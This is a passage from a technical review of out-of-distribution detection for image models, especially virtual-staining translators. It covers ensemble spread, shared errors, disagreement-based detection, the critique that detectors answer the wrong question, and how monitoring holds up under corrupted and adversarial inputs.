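
The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions a definition of OOD inputs that allows for both views. They are inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For example, a hospital could decide not to use a liver model on kidneys, even if the images look good.

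This is a good argument for checking inputs, but a weaker one for checking them with ensemble spread, because the validated scope can differ from the training distribution. If a company trains a model on images from three scanners and validates it on one, images from the other two are familiar to the model but outside the validated scope, and the spread on them will probably be low. A program could instead check the scanner and body part in the image file's metadata.

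Metadata can be wrong, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) cites a study that found frequent labeling errors in CT exams. Checking the image itself is therefore useful, but histograms and feature distances measure unfamiliarity more directly than spread does. Similarly, the European aviation regulator distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). Ensemble-based OOD detection belongs to output monitoring, because it checks whether the ensemble's outputs are consistent.

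### Errors that all members share

How much the spread can reveal about wrong outputs follows from an exact identity. Suppose $K$ members predict $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_K$ for a pixel with true value $y$, and let $\bar y$ be their mean. Each member's error has two parts:

$$\hat y_k-y=(\hat y_k-\bar y)+(\bar y-y)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the members produces a cross term, $2(\bar y-y)\cdot\frac1K\sum_k(\hat y_k-\bar y)$. It is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. What remains is

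$$\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_k-y)^2}_{\text{members' mean squared error}}=\underbrace{(\bar y-y)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

Suppose four members predict 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42, and the true value $y$ is 0.80. Their mean is 0.40, so its squared error is 0.16. The spread is 0.0002, about 0.1% of the members' mean squared error of 0.1602. If $y$ were 0.40, the mean would be right and the spread would still be 0.0002. The spread does not depend on $y$, so no threshold on it can separate these two cases.

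A large spread does guarantee that the members are wrong on average, but their mean may still be right. If the members predict 0.60, 0.80, 0.80 and 1.00 for the same pixel, the spread is 0.02, a hundred times larger than before, and the mean has no error at all. This matters for the cell and liver ensembles, which use the mean image as the prediction. Oh and colleagues instead pick one member's image at random to avoid blurring. The expected squared error of such an image is at least as large as the spread. (Their own measure of disagreement is image similarity, for which the identity does not hold exactly.)

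Spread would predict error well if the true value behaved like another ensemble member drawn from the same distribution. The expected squared error of the mean would then be $(1+1/K)$ times the variance. For the four predictions near 0.40, the sample variance is about 0.00027, so the expected squared error would be 0.00033. The actual squared error is 480 times larger.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show the same failure in a trained ensemble. They generated noisy points from a curve that is hard to learn at one end and simple at the other. At the hard end, regularization, which favors simpler functions during training, kept the members from following the curve, yet the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The members' variance outputs, which estimate the noise in the data, were too high because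 they included the shared error.

The ensemble also missed part of the ordinary variation between models, because its members had different random seeds but the same training data. Jiménez and colleagues compared it with networks trained on 20 datasets, with ten seeds each, and found that it captured the variation between seeds but not between datasets. For example, if a different set of training patients would shift a prediction by a standard deviation of 0.10 and a different seed by 0.02, the total variance is 0.0104, and the ensemble measures only 0.0004 of it, or about 4%.

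They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for shared error on held-out data with true targets. In virtual staining, this means staining some samples from each new setting, because shared error may differ between familiar and new tissue. Making the ensemble members less alike could also expose some of the shared error, as van Harten and colleagues tried to do by training each CycleGAN on slices cut in a different direction.

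Low spread can accompany large errors in real translation models too. In the liver study, CycleDiffusion had the lowest spread and the largest collagen error. In *TotalSynth*, the variance decreased on outside scans while the error increased.

### Does disagreement explain why ensembles detect unfamiliar images?

Ensembles often detect unfamiliar images better than single networks, and the usual explanation is that their members disagree more on such images. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this explanation in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using five classifiers trained on 200 classes of everyday photographs. Their nine sets of unfamiliar images included similar objects from other classes, textures, colonoscopy frames and images of colorectal tissue.

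For a classifier, entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The entropy $\mathcal H$ of the ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy of the members}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{MI}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The mutual information (MI) is zero when all $M$ members give the same probabilities $p_m$. The table shows averages over the unfamiliar sets. The last column is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate.

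| Score | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Total entropy, ensemble | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average entropy, ensemble | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Disagreement, ensemble | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Energy, single network | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Average energy, ensemble | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Disagreement did worse than the entropy of a single network, and adding it to the members' average entropy made almost no difference. This is because members have to be confident to disagree strongly. If they all assign 50% to each of two classes, the total entropy is as high as it can be with two classes, but the disagreement is zero. Many unfamiliar images made all the members unsure in this way. But disagreement was the best score on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained network classified them confidently.

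Xia and Bouganis suggest a simpler explanation for the ensemble's advantage. Each member is an imperfect OOD detector, and different members make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. This also explains why averaging helped the energy score, which does not measure disagreement.

This result is a problem for translation ensembles because a U-Net or CycleGAN without a variance head has nothing equivalent to the members' average entropy, leaving only the disagreement term. How far the problem carries over may depend on the training loss. Members trained with a pixel loss may all return the same compromise, much like classifiers that all predict 50%. Adversarially trained members produce sharp outputs, which is closer to the situation on ImageNet-O. Comparing the two kinds of ensemble on the same unfamiliar images would test this. Another option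 is to average a feature distance computed for each member, which requires no extra passes through the networks.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the broader objection that neither uncertainty scores nor feature distances measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. An uncertainty score measures whether a classifier is unsure which known label applies, and a feature distance measures whether an image's features are unusual. In one example, they tested a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks on images of dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

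Familiar images can also have high uncertainty. Photographs containing several known objects had much higher uncertainty than other familiar photographs, since more than one label was correct. The AUROC for distinguishing these multi-object photographs from unfamiliar images was only around 0.6. Pictures of striped textures were unfamiliar but had about the same uncertainty as familiar images.

A high score therefore cannot by itself distinguish an OOD error from an ordinary one. In virtual staining, it could come from a new tissue type or from familiar cells whose DNA damage is invisible in the input. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Oh and colleagues suggest staining new tissue and adding it to the training set, and rescanning slides that have microscope faults. Neither will help if the input lacks the necessary information. A second score that measures how typical the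 input's features are could help tell the cases apart. When spread is high, typical features would suggest a familiar but ambiguous tile, and unusual features an unfamiliar one. This would fail whenever the features of familiar and unfamiliar tissue overlap, as they did for cats and dogs.

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity to measure. In a Bayesian model, it comes from uncertainty about the parameters, so it vanishes with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar images still exist. They tested this by estimating the uncertainty in the last layer of a classifier. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

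That experiment is less relevant to deep ensembles than Li and colleagues suggest. It covered a single linear layer on fixed features, and enough data will determine that layer's weights. Whole networks trained from different seeds can agree on all familiar images and still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Jiménez and colleagues, who otherwise cite the objection with approval, note that variation from the random seed remains even with infinite data. Young's coin-flip example is similar, since no amount of data from one location settles the outcome at the other. Still, a larger training set could well reduce the spread on unfamiliar images in practice, so a laboratory that retrains its models on more data should retest its alarm.

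Other replies have been mixed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its findings as complementary but traces one apparent failure to a faulty benchmark, in which a class from the training data was also in the "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory book, holds the older view that the model itself must detect unfamiliar inputs, because users may not know what was in the training set.

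Translation models may be somewhat less vulnerable to the cats-and-dogs problem, because predicting every pixel of a stain requires more detail from the input than choosing among three labels. But a model that predicts collagen can still ignore features unrelated to collagen, including signs of a new disease.

Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether the goal is to detect a shift or to handle it well. Designers try to make networks insensitive to harmless changes, such as different lighting or a new scanner, but the more they succeed, the harder it is to detect those changes from the predictions. Training a classifier to be uncertain on examples of unfamiliar images improved detection in most of their tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. For virtual staining, a model that handles a new scanner well is usually more useful than one that only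 detects the change.

### Monitoring under corruption and attack

Oh and colleagues also tested whether NHP, their feature-distance detector, still finds bad translations when the inputs are unfamiliar. They corrupted the inputs in ways suited to each type of image. For the breast slides, the corruptions included compression, changes in stain color, blur, and added marker ink and bubbles. They also ran adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to the input, calculated to push the output as far as possible from the true stain or from the model's original output.

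On average, NHP achieved 49.6% of a perfect detector's benefit (its HRP) on corrupted inputs and 44.9% on adversarial ones. Both are lower than the 52.4% on ordinary test tiles, but the detector still worked. The result for attacks is more impressive because the attacks made the translations fail, while the corruptions did little harm to some models.

These figures do not show that a fixed threshold would still work. Oh and colleagues calculated HRP separately for each kind of test set, so HRP measures how well NHP ranks corrupted tiles against other corrupted tiles. Suppose clean tiles have suspicion scores between 1 and 2, while corrupted tiles score 1.0 if their translations are good and 1.5 if they are bad. The ranking within the corrupted set is perfect, but a threshold of 2, set on clean tiles, would flag none of them. A test on a realistic mixture of clean and corrupted tiles would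 be closer to what a laboratory needs.

Oh and colleagues report the corruption and attack results only for NHP. They scored ensembles on the ordinary test tiles, so it remains unknown whether ensembles would do better or worse than NHP under the same shifts. They could test this with the ten models they already trained for each task and design. Ensembles might have an advantage against an attack aimed at one member, if it does not fool the others in the same way. Blur and missing detail affect every member's input equally, so the members seem more likely to make the same errors in those cases.

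### Accurate models can be harder to monitor

Better translation models tended to have a lower HRP in a comparison that also covered unfamiliar inputs. For each staining task, Oh and colleagues measured average image quality and NHP's HRP on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial tiles, then calculated rank correlations between all pairs of these six measures. Even the HRP values on corrupted and adversarial tiles sometimes conflicted, so a model that was easy to monitor under one kind of shift could be hard to monitor under the other.

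The link between quality and HRP might come from a difference between model designs rather than from accuracy. The 20 models for each task are two designs with ten random seeds each. If every model of one design has higher quality and lower HRP than every model of the other, Kendall's τ across all 20 models is about −0.53 even when the two measures are unrelated within each design. Computing the correlation separately for each design would show whether more accurate models are harder to monitor in general.

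A model with a lower HRP can still be the better choice. A model's average quality over all rejection rates is its quality without rejection plus HRP times the gain from a perfect detector. Suppose model A has a quality of 0.80 without rejection, a possible gain of 0.10 and an HRP of 60%. Its average quality with rejection is 0.86. If model B has a quality of 0.85 without rejection, a possible gain of 0.06 and an HRP of 40%, its average is 0.874. Model B is harder to monitor but produces better images on average after rejection. A laboratory that wants to avoid rare but serious errors might still prefer model A if more of model B's worst tiles pass the check.
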